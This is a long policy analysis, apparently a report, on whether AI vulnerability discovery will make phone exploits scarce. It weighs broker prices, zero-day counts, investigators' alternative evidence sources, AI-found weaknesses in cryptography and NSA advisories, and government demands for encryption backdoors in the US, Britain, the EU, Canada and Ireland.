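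The calculation leaves out much of what matters in practice. It treats all exploits as equal, although a full iPhone chain may be worth more to an agency than dozens of exploits for old office software. One new protection can also disable several exploits at once. RAND's average covers many kinds of software and may be too long for phones, which Apple and Google have watched closely for years. The calculation also ignores exploits for patched flaws. An agency that ran short would probably spend more, and its suppliers would search harder.

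### What exploit prices show

If exploits were becoming scarce, their prices should be rising. Several brokers have published what they offer researchers for a full zero-click exploit chain. In 2019, the broker Zerodium cut its top price for iPhone exploits by $500,000, according to a memo from the European Union's computer emergency team (CERT-EU, 2019). Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said this was because iPhone exploits had "flooded" the market (9to5Mac, 2019).

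Offers then rose sharply. Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a full chain in 2019 and up to $9 million for one delivered by text message in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. 9to5Mac reported that Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for ways to break into iPhones. In spring 2026, ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, found that Crowdfense's offers were at about the same level.

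| Date | Broker | Top iPhone offer | Top Android offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million |
| Spring 2026 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million |

The table leaves out the higher offer for attacks by text message. Phone exploits were already getting more expensive before 2024, well before Mythos. ForkLog attributes the rise to richer competitors entering the market and to faster updates from Apple and Google that made exploits stop working sooner. The flat prices since then are weak evidence against a new shortage, because a broker may not revise its list often and the latest figures are from only a few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos.

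These prices are also offers, and few people know what brokers actually pay. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) does not count a price list as evidence of a sale. It treats the $900,000 that the FBI paid for the San Bernardino tool as more reliable, but that price is ten years old and was for getting into an old phone. Mark Dowd, who co-founded the company that built the tool, once told an audience that the words "up to" were "doing a lot of work" in Zerodium's list, according to an interview with him on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. The most striking offer is from the Russian broker Operation Zero, which advertised up to $20 million for full phone chains and cited high demand, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*. High demand from Russian customers could raise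 that price even if the number of exploits had not fallen.

Even reliable prices would be hard to interpret without knowing how long the exploits last. Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that buyers pay for lasting access, so an exploit loses value if it will soon stop working. A $7 million exploit costs $3.5 million per year of access if it lasts two years, but $14 million per year if it lasts six months. Access could therefore become four times as expensive while the advertised price stayed the same. The price might even fall, because buyers would pay less for exploits that will not last.

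Software makers have also started to pay more for the same exploits. In October 2025 Apple doubled its top reward for exploit chains like those in commercial spyware to $2 million, and bonuses can more than double that, Schneier noted in *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*. The reward is still well below Crowdfense's top offer, but far more than the $250,000 prize that Trend Micro lists for a full phone chain at a 2023 hacking contest run by its own bug-buying programme. A researcher who sells to Apple gives up some money in return for a legal and public sale, and the agencies lose an exploit.

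### What attacks show

Google's yearly count of exploited zero-days is another possible sign of scarcity. Google revises the figures as researchers discover older attacks. For example, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) gives the numbers Google had published by spring 2025, and Charrier and colleagues give slightly higher ones for the same years.

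| Year | Count published in 2025 | Count published in March 2026 | Of which in phone operating systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 98 | 100 | 17 |
| 2024 | 75 | 78 | 9 |
| 2025 | – | 90 | 15 |

The number for phones rose by two-thirds in 2025, but this count can rise when phones get harder to break into, because each attack then needs more flaws. Five attacks that need three flaws each add 15 to the count, more than nine attacks that need one flaw each. Charrier and colleagues explain that several of the chains discovered that year used three or more flaws, and that researchers recovered more complete chains than before.

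A low count is just as ambiguous. Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of the zero-days in 2025, a much smaller share than in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think this is partly because browsers are more secure and partly because attackers have become better at hiding. The count includes only flaws that someone detected and disclosed, so the flaws used in the best government operations are probably the least likely to be counted.

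Commercial spyware companies, at least, did not seem short of exploits before Mythos. Google could link 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 to a type of attacker, and 18 of those definitely or probably to commercial surveillance vendors, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. For the first time since Google began keeping track, these companies and their customers accounted for more zero-days than traditional state espionage groups did. In March 2026 researchers reported two iPhone exploit chains, Coruna and DarkSword, which iVerify says attackers used on a mass scale. An attacker with a scarce exploit would normally use it on only a few valuable targets to avoid discovery.

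Google's September figures are the best evidence from after Mythos, and they show more exploitation overall without a surge in new zero-days. They don't give separate numbers for phones or government hackers. The full zero-day count for 2026 will probably come out in spring 2027. A fall in phone zero-days would fit Green's forecast, especially if brokers were also paying more for exploits that stopped working sooner.

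The agencies' public statements would be less useful than either measure. An agency that wants Congress to require backdoors has a reason to exaggerate its losses, as the FBI's inflated count of locked phones showed. An agency that still has plenty of exploits has a reason to say nothing, so that its targets keep trusting their phones.

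## What could investigators still use if hacking stopped working?

Police who could no longer hack phones would still have cloud backups, company records, location data and witnesses. Intelligence services would lose more, because many of their targets live abroad, use foreign services and keep their phones out of agents' reach. AI might restore some access by breaking the encryption itself. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but withheld the details. Those weaknesses probably don't help police unlock a phone.

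### What companies hold

A cloud backup is the closest substitute for the phone. Apple can give police an iCloud backup in response to a warrant, and the backup often includes the key to the owner's stored iMessages. But a backup can be out of date. The last backup of the San Bernardino phone that Apple gave the FBI was from 19 October 2015, six weeks before the attack. Since December 2022 Apple has also offered Advanced Data Protection, a setting that encrypts backups with keys the company does not hold, but it is off by default.

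Messaging companies also have metadata, though some keep far more than others. An internal FBI guide from January 2021, obtained by the transparency group Property of the People, lists what each company could provide. WhatsApp could report whom a suspect was messaging, with updates every 15 minutes. Signal could give only the dates when the user registered and last connected. Metadata can expose an accomplice or disprove an alibi, but it doesn't show what two people agreed to do. Intelligence services can act on much less evidence than a court would accept, and the former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata."

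### Location records and purchased data

Mobile phone companies record which masts a phone connects to. In *Carpenter v. United States*, the government used 12,898 location points, covering 127 days, against a man accused of robbery. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for records like these. Such records can show that a phone was near a crime scene, but they can't prove who was carrying it or what that person did there.

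Police have also asked Google to identify every phone that was near a crime scene at a given time. Google received 982 of these "geofence" warrants in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020. In December 2023 it announced that it would store users' location history on their own phones, where Google could not search it for the police. So a company can cut off police access to location data as well as to messages.

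Cameras can follow people who leave their phones at home. Police have used Flock's number-plate cameras at least hundreds of times to look for people by description, such as "person on skateboard", according to 404 Media reporting that Schneier quotes. The cameras can also lead police to the wrong person. Police once recorded a stolen plate without the small number in its middle, so Flock's system flagged a writer's car whose plate had the same large characters, and officers arrested him. Flock said its system had correctly found what police had asked for.

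Agencies can buy some data without going to a judge. Schneier noted in the same newsletter that ICE is buying access to credit card records. Purchased records can show where a suspect shops and travels, but they rarely contain private conversations. Someone who pays in cash and leaves their phone behind will also be missing from much of the data.

### Getting help from people

Investigators could still get end-to-end encrypted messages from the people who received them. In 2018 prosecutors accused Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, of trying to influence witnesses through WhatsApp and Telegram. The FBI got messages from the people he had contacted and from his iCloud account. Police can also seize an accomplice's phone. These methods yield little if nobody cooperates and the messages delete automatically, and someone who plans an attack alone may not have messaged anyone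 about it.

Informants can reveal plans that no one wrote down, and some can help investigators read private messages. In 2018 one gave the FBI control of Anom, a new brand of encrypted phone for criminals, which then secretly copied every message to the police. By June 2021 police had collected 27 million messages from more than 12,000 phones and made over 800 arrests. This was a backdoor, but it exposed only the people who used those phones. The operation also took almost three years, and criminals are now more suspicious of such products.

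Physical surveillance can capture information that encryption doesn't protect. A hidden microphone can record speech, and a well-placed camera can record a suspect typing a passcode. But officers first have to know whom to watch and get close enough, and following one person around the clock takes a large team. They also can't observe what the suspect did before the surveillance began.

If police already have the phone, a court might order the suspect to unlock it. American courts disagree on whether this violates the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. Pennsylvania's supreme court refused to compel a password in 2019, but New Jersey's allowed an order for passcodes the next year. Comey had argued that a guilty man would prefer a short sentence for contempt, but Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police officer, spent more than four years in jail for refusing to decrypt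 his hard drives. An appeals court ordered his release in 2020 because federal law limited such confinement to 18 months. In Britain, refusing is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, or five in national security and child indecency cases.

Investigators can also steal a password or trick someone into giving it up. In July, Schneier linked to the story of a fraud victim who lost control of an email account after reading a security code to the thief. Schneier pointed out that most people's other accounts depend on their email account. An agency with legal authority could use the same trick. In February 2025, Google reported that Russian-aligned spies had gotten targets to scan a malicious QR code that linked the spies' device to the target's Signal account. The spies could then read new messages as they arrived, without exploiting any flaw in Signal's software. The trick usually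 works only if the target makes a mistake, and a careful target may notice the extra device.

### Who would lose the most

These routes work much better against a suspect in custody than against a foreign official.

| Route | Suspect at home whose phone police have seized | Foreign target whose phone is still in use |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud backups | A warrant works if the provider holds the keys | The provider may be foreign and refuse |
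| Metadata and location | Local companies must answer court orders | An agency may have to intercept or steal the records |
| Passcode | Some courts will order the suspect to reveal it | No American court can enforce an order |
| The other party | Police can seize an accomplice's phone or offer a deal | An agency needs a source among the target's contacts |
| Stolen or tricked credentials | Can open online accounts, usually not the phone | May be the best way to read new messages |

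Police might also keep their forensic tools, which Green's forecast did not cover. They would lose the most in cases such as kidnappings, where they need to read messages immediately. Spy agencies are normally in that position. They want to know what a foreign minister will do next week, and they usually can't ask for the phone because that would reveal their interest.

### Have police gained more evidence than they lost?

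Opponents of backdoors argue that digital life has given police more evidence than encryption has taken away. A detective in 1990 could not ask for four months of a suspect's movements or the names of everyone who had written to the suspect. *Encryption and Globalization 15 Years Later*, a 2026 law article, extends this argument to end-to-end encryption. According to the abstract, which Schneier reprints, the article describes five ways such encryption works in practice, each with different consequences for lawful access. It concludes that encryption blocks police less completely than officials often assume, and that new demands to restrict it deserve great scepticism.

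Officials reply that more data doesn't help if the crucial part is missing. Metadata can show that two men spoke 40 times, but not whether they were planning a murder, which a jury may need to know. Old backups also can't replace live interception when the crime hasn't happened yet.

The US courts' annual wiretap reports contain evidence for both sides. In 2014, the year of Comey's speech, investigators encountered encryption in 25 of 3,554 authorised wiretaps and failed to read the messages in only four. In 2019, they encountered it in about 460 of 3,225, or one in seven, and failed to read the messages in about 440. These figures probably understate the loss, because investigators have little reason to request a wiretap they expect to produce unreadable data. Still, they encountered no encryption in most of the 2019 wiretaps.

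Police as a whole have probably gained evidence, even though some investigations have lost the only evidence that mattered. The wiretap reports don't show how many cases failed for this reason. Police also have difficulties unrelated to encryption. When William Carter and Jennifer Daskal surveyed American law enforcement officials for a 2018 report, the most common complaint was not knowing which company held the data they needed. Training and better legal procedures would help with that, but they wouldn't let police read encrypted messages such as those sent on Signal.

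### Could AI break the encryption itself?

Phones and messaging apps use two kinds of cryptography. A symmetric cipher encrypts and decrypts with the same secret key. The most common is AES, which protects most of the data on a locked phone. Public-key cryptography lets two devices agree on a secret key while others are listening. Messaging apps use it to set up the keys for a conversation, often with elliptic curves, a kind of mathematics in which one calculation is easy but reversing it is supposed to be impractical. A weakness in elliptic curves could therefore expose recorded encrypted messages but leave the data on a locked phone protected.

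On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that Mythos had found, one on each kind of cryptography. Neither broke a cipher that anyone was using. The first attacked HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. Green explained in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that the attack roughly halves HAWK's security in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. Doubling the key size could repair HAWK, but it would then lose the efficiency that was its main attraction. Mythos also wrote code that broke a deliberately weakened version of HAWK in a few hours.

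The second attack was on a reduced form of AES. The full cipher scrambles data in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the key size, and the attack works on only seven. It needs 2⁸⁹ cipher operations and 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions of text the attacker has chosen. Collecting those encryptions at a trillion a second would take more than a trillion years. The attack was a modest improvement on one from 2013.

Green thought symmetric ciphers would be hard for AI to break because their designers make them deliberately messy. Public-key systems instead need a neat mathematical problem that is easy to compute in one direction and hard to reverse without the secret key. People have found only a few suitable problems, and Green argued that too few researchers had studied them to rule out better attacks. The HAWK result worried him because it came from applying well-known tools more thoroughly. But in July he was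 fairly optimistic, because the world was already replacing its public-key systems, which made it a good time to discover weaknesses.

By October Green was much less cheerful. According to Schneier, he wrote a series of posts on X about the possibility that AI could vastly outperform people at breaking both kinds of cipher. Schneier disagreed, and has more faith in cryptographers' habit of over-engineering. For example, the new attack on AES would have to get through at least three more rounds, and also become practical, to break the full cipher.

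Schneier gave a related reason for confidence in encryption in his 2 June essay, *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*. Adding one bit to a key takes the defender very little extra work but doubles the attacker's, while in software security the advantage can change overnight. Longer keys protect well against faster searching, but less well against a new mathematical shortcut, which can make a key much weaker than its length suggests. Schneier also wrote that AI was not advancing cryptography, a claim that was out of date within two months.

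### What is known about the discoveries of late 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published more results, this time on lattices, the mathematics behind the main new standards meant to resist quantum computers. One of the papers describes an attack that would need a quantum computer. Steven Bellovin, a co-author of *Lawful Hacking*, joked in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the computer would have to be noticeably larger than the universe. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack did not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though the panel expected the attack to improve. The US standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it remained confident in both standards.

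On 2 December, the NSA gave a more serious warning, telling the operators of national security systems to move to the new standards faster. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

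OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, do not affect NIST's new standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

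Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA told organisations to look for systems that use those curves, but still accepted RSA, an older public-key method, and the larger curve P-384 as temporary measures. Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because AI companies had found it and the NSA mentioned no leap in quantum hardware. Bellovin read the advice similarly. The inference is strong, but int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) points out that no public paper describes the weakness or how far it goes.

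Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, at first told people to assume that the problem affected RSA too. He then retreated to telling them to follow the NSA's guidelines, as Shostack (2026) noted in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*.

Several other claims rest on anonymous sources. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. A Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two people who said all three companies had paused such research at the NSA's request. They also said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive work and a rule giving it the first look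 at important findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to make such decisions. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the plan would fail because foreign companies could do the same research. If Soghoian is right, an American agency could not count on keeping a new codebreaking method to itself for long.

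Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA already knew of an attack on 256-bit curves that AI later rediscovered, and that the attack takes a lot of computing power. If so, the NSA and its allies could have decrypted selected recordings of traffic from Signal, WhatsApp and the main browsers, which used such curves by default for years. His main evidence, that the NSA left the 256-bit curve P-256 off its 2015 list of approved algorithms, is weak. The list covered information up to top secret, for which the agency had already required P-384.

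### How secure software and weak ciphers could coexist

Bug-hunting AI could remove every mistake in a program's code without strengthening a weak cipher the program uses. It is also common for spyware, such as Pegasus, to exploit software flaws to get around strong encryption. Over the next few years, phones could become very hard to hack while some of the messages they sent in the past become readable.

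To exploit a weak cipher, an agency must have recorded the encrypted traffic. The NSA and its foreign counterparts do this on a large scale, but a local police department generally doesn't. The first attacks may also be too expensive for most agencies. Valsorda suggested that this might be why officials denied a "widespread" threat. And an intelligence service with a secret method would be reluctant to let prosecutors explain it in court. So even a break in elliptic curves would do little to help the police who complain most about going dark.

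Repairing a cipher, unlike patching a phone, requires both ends of a conversation to adopt the new method, and it protects only the messages they send afterwards. Anyone who recorded the old ones can keep them until an attack becomes practical. SMBlog notes that the NSA worries about secrets that must last 75 years or more, while most people don't care who reads their shopping history by then. Some apps already have protection against quantum computers. Signal added it to its key agreement in September 2023, and Apple added it to iMessage in early 2024. Both still use elliptic curves as well, so breaking the curves alone would not expose conversations protected this way.

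Weak mathematics could even make hacking possible again. An agency that could forge the maker's digital signature, which the FBI needed from Apple in 2016, might install its own system software on a phone whose code had no flaws. That would depend on which signature method the maker uses, how much the forgery costs and whether the agency can deliver the software to the phone. The NSA has nevertheless told organisations to replace the vulnerable methods, including those they use for signatures. Doing so would gradually remove this option as well.

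## Would a shortage of exploits bring back demands for backdoors?

A shortage of exploits would probably make American officials press harder for backdoors, but governments also press for them when hacking works. In 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to keep encrypted backups readable. Canada, Ireland and the European Union have since drawn up bills or plans for more access. Spyware and phone-unlocking tools were on sale throughout. American officials have been much quieter in their demands for backdoors, and they would need a new act of Congress to get them.

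### Why losing exploits could matter

Green argues that an agency that can already hack into phones can do without an unpopular backdoor law that might take years to pass. Exploits also give companies an answer when officials ask for help, as in the San Bernardino case. A shortage of exploits would give agencies more reason to seek such a law and leave companies without that answer.

*No middle ground*, a 2018 paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, makes a European version of this argument. It says that intelligence agencies regard a loss of access as unacceptable, and that stockpiling exploits is the only alternative to backdoors, key escrow (storing copies of users' keys for the government) and forcing companies to weaken encryption. If both claims are right, agencies that run out of exploits will turn to one of the other three. Hennessey (2016), in *Lawful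 hacking and the case for a strategic approach to “Going Dark”*, had likewise urged Washington to treat lawful hacking as a practical answer to the problem.

But a shortage of remotely exploitable flaws would mainly hurt intelligence services, while the strongest public campaigning for backdoors has come from law enforcement officials such as Comey, Rosenstein and Wray. A backdoor in American products would help intelligence services spy on foreigners who kept using them, but a careful target could switch to an app from another country. Public pressure for backdoors might therefore be weaker than the loss of capability suggests, unless police tools fail as well.

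### What happened after the FBI got in

If Green is right, pressure for backdoors should rise when agencies lose access and fall when they get it back. Comey's speech, given a month after Apple gave up its ability to unlock iPhones, is an example of the rise, but examples of the fall are harder to find.

In 2016, prosecutors dropped their case against Apple once the FBI had opened the San Bernardino phone. But about two weeks later, Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein published a draft bill, never enacted, that would have required companies to give courts readable data or the technical help needed to get it.

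In July 2019, when GrayKey was already on the market, Attorney General William Barr gave a major speech on backdoors. According to Schneier's blog entries tagged "crypto wars," Barr admitted that backdoors make products less secure but argued that they were worth it. That December, a gunman killed three people at a naval air station in Pensacola, Florida, and Barr publicly asked Apple to help open the gunman's two iPhones. In May 2020, the FBI announced that it had got into them without Apple's help. Barr and Wray used the announcement to complain about Apple and ask for a lasting solution. Five weeks later, three Republican senators introduced the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act, the most sweeping American backdoor bill of the past decade.

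Wray still wanted help because the method had taken months to develop and worked on only a limited range of phones. Hacking solved the Pensacola problem but did nothing for a county detective with a newer phone to unlock and no budget. In *Exploring Lawful Hacking as a Possible Answer to the “Going Dark” Debate*, a law review article from the same year, Liguori describes a debate that had intensified over the years.

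Police also argue for access on principle, whether or not they can hack devices. As Preneel summarises their case, their role is to protect society, warrants have always given them access to information, and technology should not change that. Someone who believes this will want built-in access even if the FBI can open every phone it seizes.

Exploits did not end the demands for backdoors. They may have kept those demands from succeeding, because a legislator who knows that the FBI got into a phone without Apple's help has less reason to confront the company. Nobody can know how Congress would have reacted in 2020 if the Pensacola phones had stayed locked.

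### Britain's orders to Apple

Britain is the best example supporting the view that governments want built-in access whether or not hacking works. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets British police and intelligence agencies hack devices. It also lets a minister issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to be able to help with later warrants. The company must keep the notice secret. Green explained in *Three questions about Apple, encryption, and the U.K.* that a notice could make Apple change an end-to-end encrypted system so that it held a copy of the user's key.

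The Washington Post revealed in February 2025 that Apple had received such a notice the month before. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, Apple's optional encryption for iCloud backups. The Post reported that the government wanted a "blanket capability to view fully encrypted material", rather than help with one account. The law did not clearly limit such orders to people in Britain, as Apple's lawyers had warned Parliament in 2024.

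Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users on 21 February 2025 but kept it elsewhere. The change gave the British government much of what it wanted, because Apple can read ordinary backups. Green had expected Apple to withdraw the setting before considering a more drastic step, such as leaving the British market. Building the access secretly would have invited China and others to ask for the same.

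Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" about the demand and ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared it to something one hears about with China. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Britain then issued a narrower order covering only British users, and Apple went back to court to challenge it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*.

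The government refused for almost two years to confirm that it had given Apple a notice. On 19 November 2026 three judges rejected that position and confirmed the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), a case that also involved the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty. They have not yet decided whether the notice was lawful. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, expects a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027. The text of the notice is still secret, and users outside Britain could still turn on the encrypted backups as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

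After the ruling, a government spokesperson made two arguments that do not depend on whether exploits are scarce. The spokesperson compared online data to a criminal's home, parcel or car, which a judge can already let police search, and said that Apple had helped investigators for years and the notice only required it to remain able to do so.

The timing gives Green some support. The order came about two years after Apple introduced the encrypted setting, so the British government was reacting to a loss of access. But it was losing a cheap, routine way to get data from Apple with a warrant. British agencies could still hack phones in January 2025, and they did not treat hacking as an adequate replacement.

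### Plans in Europe and Canada

The European Commission published a roadmap for lawful access to data in June 2025. It promised a technology roadmap on encryption in 2026, to look for ways to give police access to encrypted data while protecting cybersecurity. It also planned more work on forensic tools for seized devices and, from 2030, stronger decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency. The Commission was thus planning better ways to break in while it studied access through the provider. An expert group that advised it had gone further in 2024 and recommended "lawful access by design".

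The EU's message-scanning proposal, which opponents call Chat Control, has a different purpose, which is to find child sexual abuse material and adults who groom children. The Commission's original proposal, from May 2022, would have let authorities order a messaging service to scan its users' messages, even encrypted ones. Because the service cannot read encrypted messages, software on the phone would have had to check messages before encrypting them. In November 2025, after Germany refused to support compulsory scanning, the member states agreed on a version without it. Feisty Duck's *Messaging encryption has come a long way but falls short* describes the fight as less intense in 2026, though not over.

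Police use exploits to hack people they already suspect, while this kind of scanning searches everyone's messages to find suspects. Exploits could not replace it, however many were on sale, so a shortage of them would do little to change the reasons for scanning.

In January 2026 the Irish government approved plans for a Communications (Interception and Lawful Access) Bill. The bill would replace a 1993 law and extend interception to modern messaging services, including encrypted ones. It would also give police a clear legal basis for using spyware. Because the bill covers access through both companies and hacking, the government evidently sees the two as complements. Ireland's choices matter abroad because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin.

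In June 2025, Canada's government introduced Bill C-2, which would have let ministers order electronic service providers to build and maintain ways to give investigators access. A company could refuse if this would create a "systemic vulnerability", but the bill let the government define that term by regulation. After strong opposition, ministers moved most of the bill's border measures into another bill that October, without the access powers. They brought those powers back in March 2026 in Bill C-22.

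The Royal Canadian Mounted Police were already hacking phones. They told Parliament in 2022 that they had used spyware on 49 devices in 32 investigations since 2017. That is about ten devices a year for a national police force, which helps explain why having working exploits did not satisfy the people drafting these bills.

| Demand | Was hacking available? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's first order to Apple, January 2025 | Yes, under the 2016 act | Apple withdrew the setting in Britain, and the government later issued a narrower order |
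| EU scanning proposal, May 2022 | Yes, but it could not do the same job | Member states dropped compulsory scanning in November 2025 |
| EU roadmap, June 2025 | Yes, in many member states | The Commission planned a separate study of encryption for 2026 |
| Canada's Bill C-2, June 2025 | Yes, on a small scale | The access powers returned in Bill C-22 in March 2026 |
| Ireland's interception plans, January 2026 | Tools were on sale, but the legal basis was unclear | The government began work on a bill that covers both |

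All five began before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so AI's effect on the supply of exploits cannot have caused them. They show that governments can demand access without a shortage, but not how much harder the same governments would push if hacking failed. Green could also fairly reply that he was writing mainly about the United States.

### The United States since 2025

The public record of 2025 and early 2026 fits Green's description of an American debate in hibernation. The best-known official statements opposed backdoors, at least those demanded by foreign governments. Gabbard and Trump criticized Britain, and in August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned American companies that weakening their encryption to please a foreign government might break U.S. consumer law.

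The FBI has not given up its own request. It says it supports "responsibly managed" encryption, meaning encryption that lets the company produce readable data when a court orders it. End-to-end encryption does not meet that standard. But in these years neither the bureau nor the Justice Department has run a public campaign like Comey's in 2014 or Barr's in 2019 and 2020.

Congress, too, focused mostly on Britain. A House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing in June 2025 on foreign demands for Americans' data. Green and Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had proposed in the Wall Street Journal that Congress forbid American companies to install backdoors for foreign governments. A company would then have to break American law to obey a secret order from London, so it could not comply quietly. Senator Ron Wyden had released a draft bill on the same problem in February 2025.

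Child safety has produced more domestic pressure than locked phones have. The STOP CSAM Act, reintroduced in the Senate in 2025, would make it easier for victims of child abuse to sue online services. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that it would punish companies for offering encryption. A Florida bill would have required social media companies to provide a way to decrypt minors' messages for the police. The state senate passed it in 2025, but it died in the house.

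This quiet makes the United States a better test of Green's mechanism than Britain, where demand for backdoors was already strong. If exploits become scarce in 2027 and 2028 and the FBI starts campaigning for backdoors again, citing failed hacks, that would be good evidence for his argument. A campaign that followed a terrorist attack or focused on child abuse would be harder to interpret.

### What American law can compel now

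CALEA, the 1994 wiretapping law, would not give the FBI a backdoor. It does not require carriers to decrypt messages when they do not hold the key, and it exempts "information services", a category that covers much of internet messaging. It also bars law enforcement agencies from requiring a particular design for equipment or services. Regulators extended CALEA in 2005 to broadband providers and to internet calling services that connect with the telephone network, but they did not change its treatment of encryption.

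The All Writs Act is more flexible, and its limits are less certain. It lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how much the order would burden it, and whether the FBI could record the numbers without its help.

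A shortage of exploits would strengthen the government's case on the last of these points. If no supplier can open a phone, prosecutors could argue, with better evidence than they had in 2016, that they need the maker's help. They would still have to show that the law allows a judge to make a company write software against its own security. Orenstein, the Brooklyn magistrate, thought the law did not allow this, partly because Congress had considered giving the government such powers and had not done so. No appeals court has settled the question.

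Even a victory would have limited effect, because the act supports orders in particular cases. A judge could perhaps make Apple help with one phone, but could hardly order it to redesign all future phones so that it can help. An order is also useless if the company cannot get at the data.

The government has also tried a third law, the Wiretap Act, which requires communications companies to give investigators the technical assistance they need for an authorised wiretap. In 2018, in a gang case in Fresno, California, prosecutors tried to hold Facebook in contempt for failing to wiretap encrypted voice calls on its Messenger app. Reuters reported that the judge ruled against the prosecutors in a sealed decision.

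Congress would therefore have to pass a new law to require general access. The law would need to cover phone makers and messaging services, override CALEA's limits on design mandates and require companies to keep the ability to decrypt. The 2020 bill, which is a fair model, would have applied to devices that sell more than a million units a year in the United States and to services with more than a million monthly users there. It also allowed the attorney general to order smaller companies to develop the capability. It would not have helped with a free app whose foreign developers ignore American courts. Companies would probably also challenge a new law as compelled speech, the First Amendment argument that Apple made in 2016.

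### Delayed patches, withheld findings and targeted updates

A government short of exploits could try something less drastic than demanding backdoors, such as asking a software maker to delay a patch while agents use the flaw. Schneier's *Security Risks of Government Hacking* recommended that police report every flaw and hack with it only until the patch arrives, much as Bellovin and colleagues had proposed. AI shortens the time between report and patch, so agencies would have a reason to lengthen it.

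Delaying patches could help agencies a lot. Suppose an agency reports ten useful flaws a year and can use each one for 30 days before patches reach its targets. It would have an average of 0.8 working exploits at any time (10 × 30 ÷ 365). If software makers waited another 90 days to release each patch, the average would rise to 3.3. But every other user would also be exposed for those 90 days, and criminals can use AI to look for the same flaws.

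No government appears to have openly proposed delaying security patches to keep its exploits working. Britain has come closest, with a 2024 amendment to its surveillance law that lets ministers require a company to notify them before making changes that would reduce its ability to help with warrants. A company that asks for a review of a capability notice must not make such changes during the review. Apple objected that this could let Britain delay security features worldwide, while the government said that notification was not a veto. The rule seems to concern the company's own ability to help, so it probably does not cover an ordinary patch for a flaw that only a government agency knows how to exploit.

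Other governments require companies to report flaws early. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry passes reports to the state security service. Since September 2026, the EU has given makers 24 hours to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The EU rule is meant for defense, but security experts had warned that governments could misuse the reports for spying. Neither rule requires a company to leave a flaw unfixed.

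The NSA has already asked AI developers to withhold what their models find, at least in cryptography. At its request, Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November 2026, and Anthropic had been holding back since October, according to anonymous sources in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story. The sources said the NSA had shared proposed rules with the companies, including limits on what commercial users could do. OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they already restrict customers' ability to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

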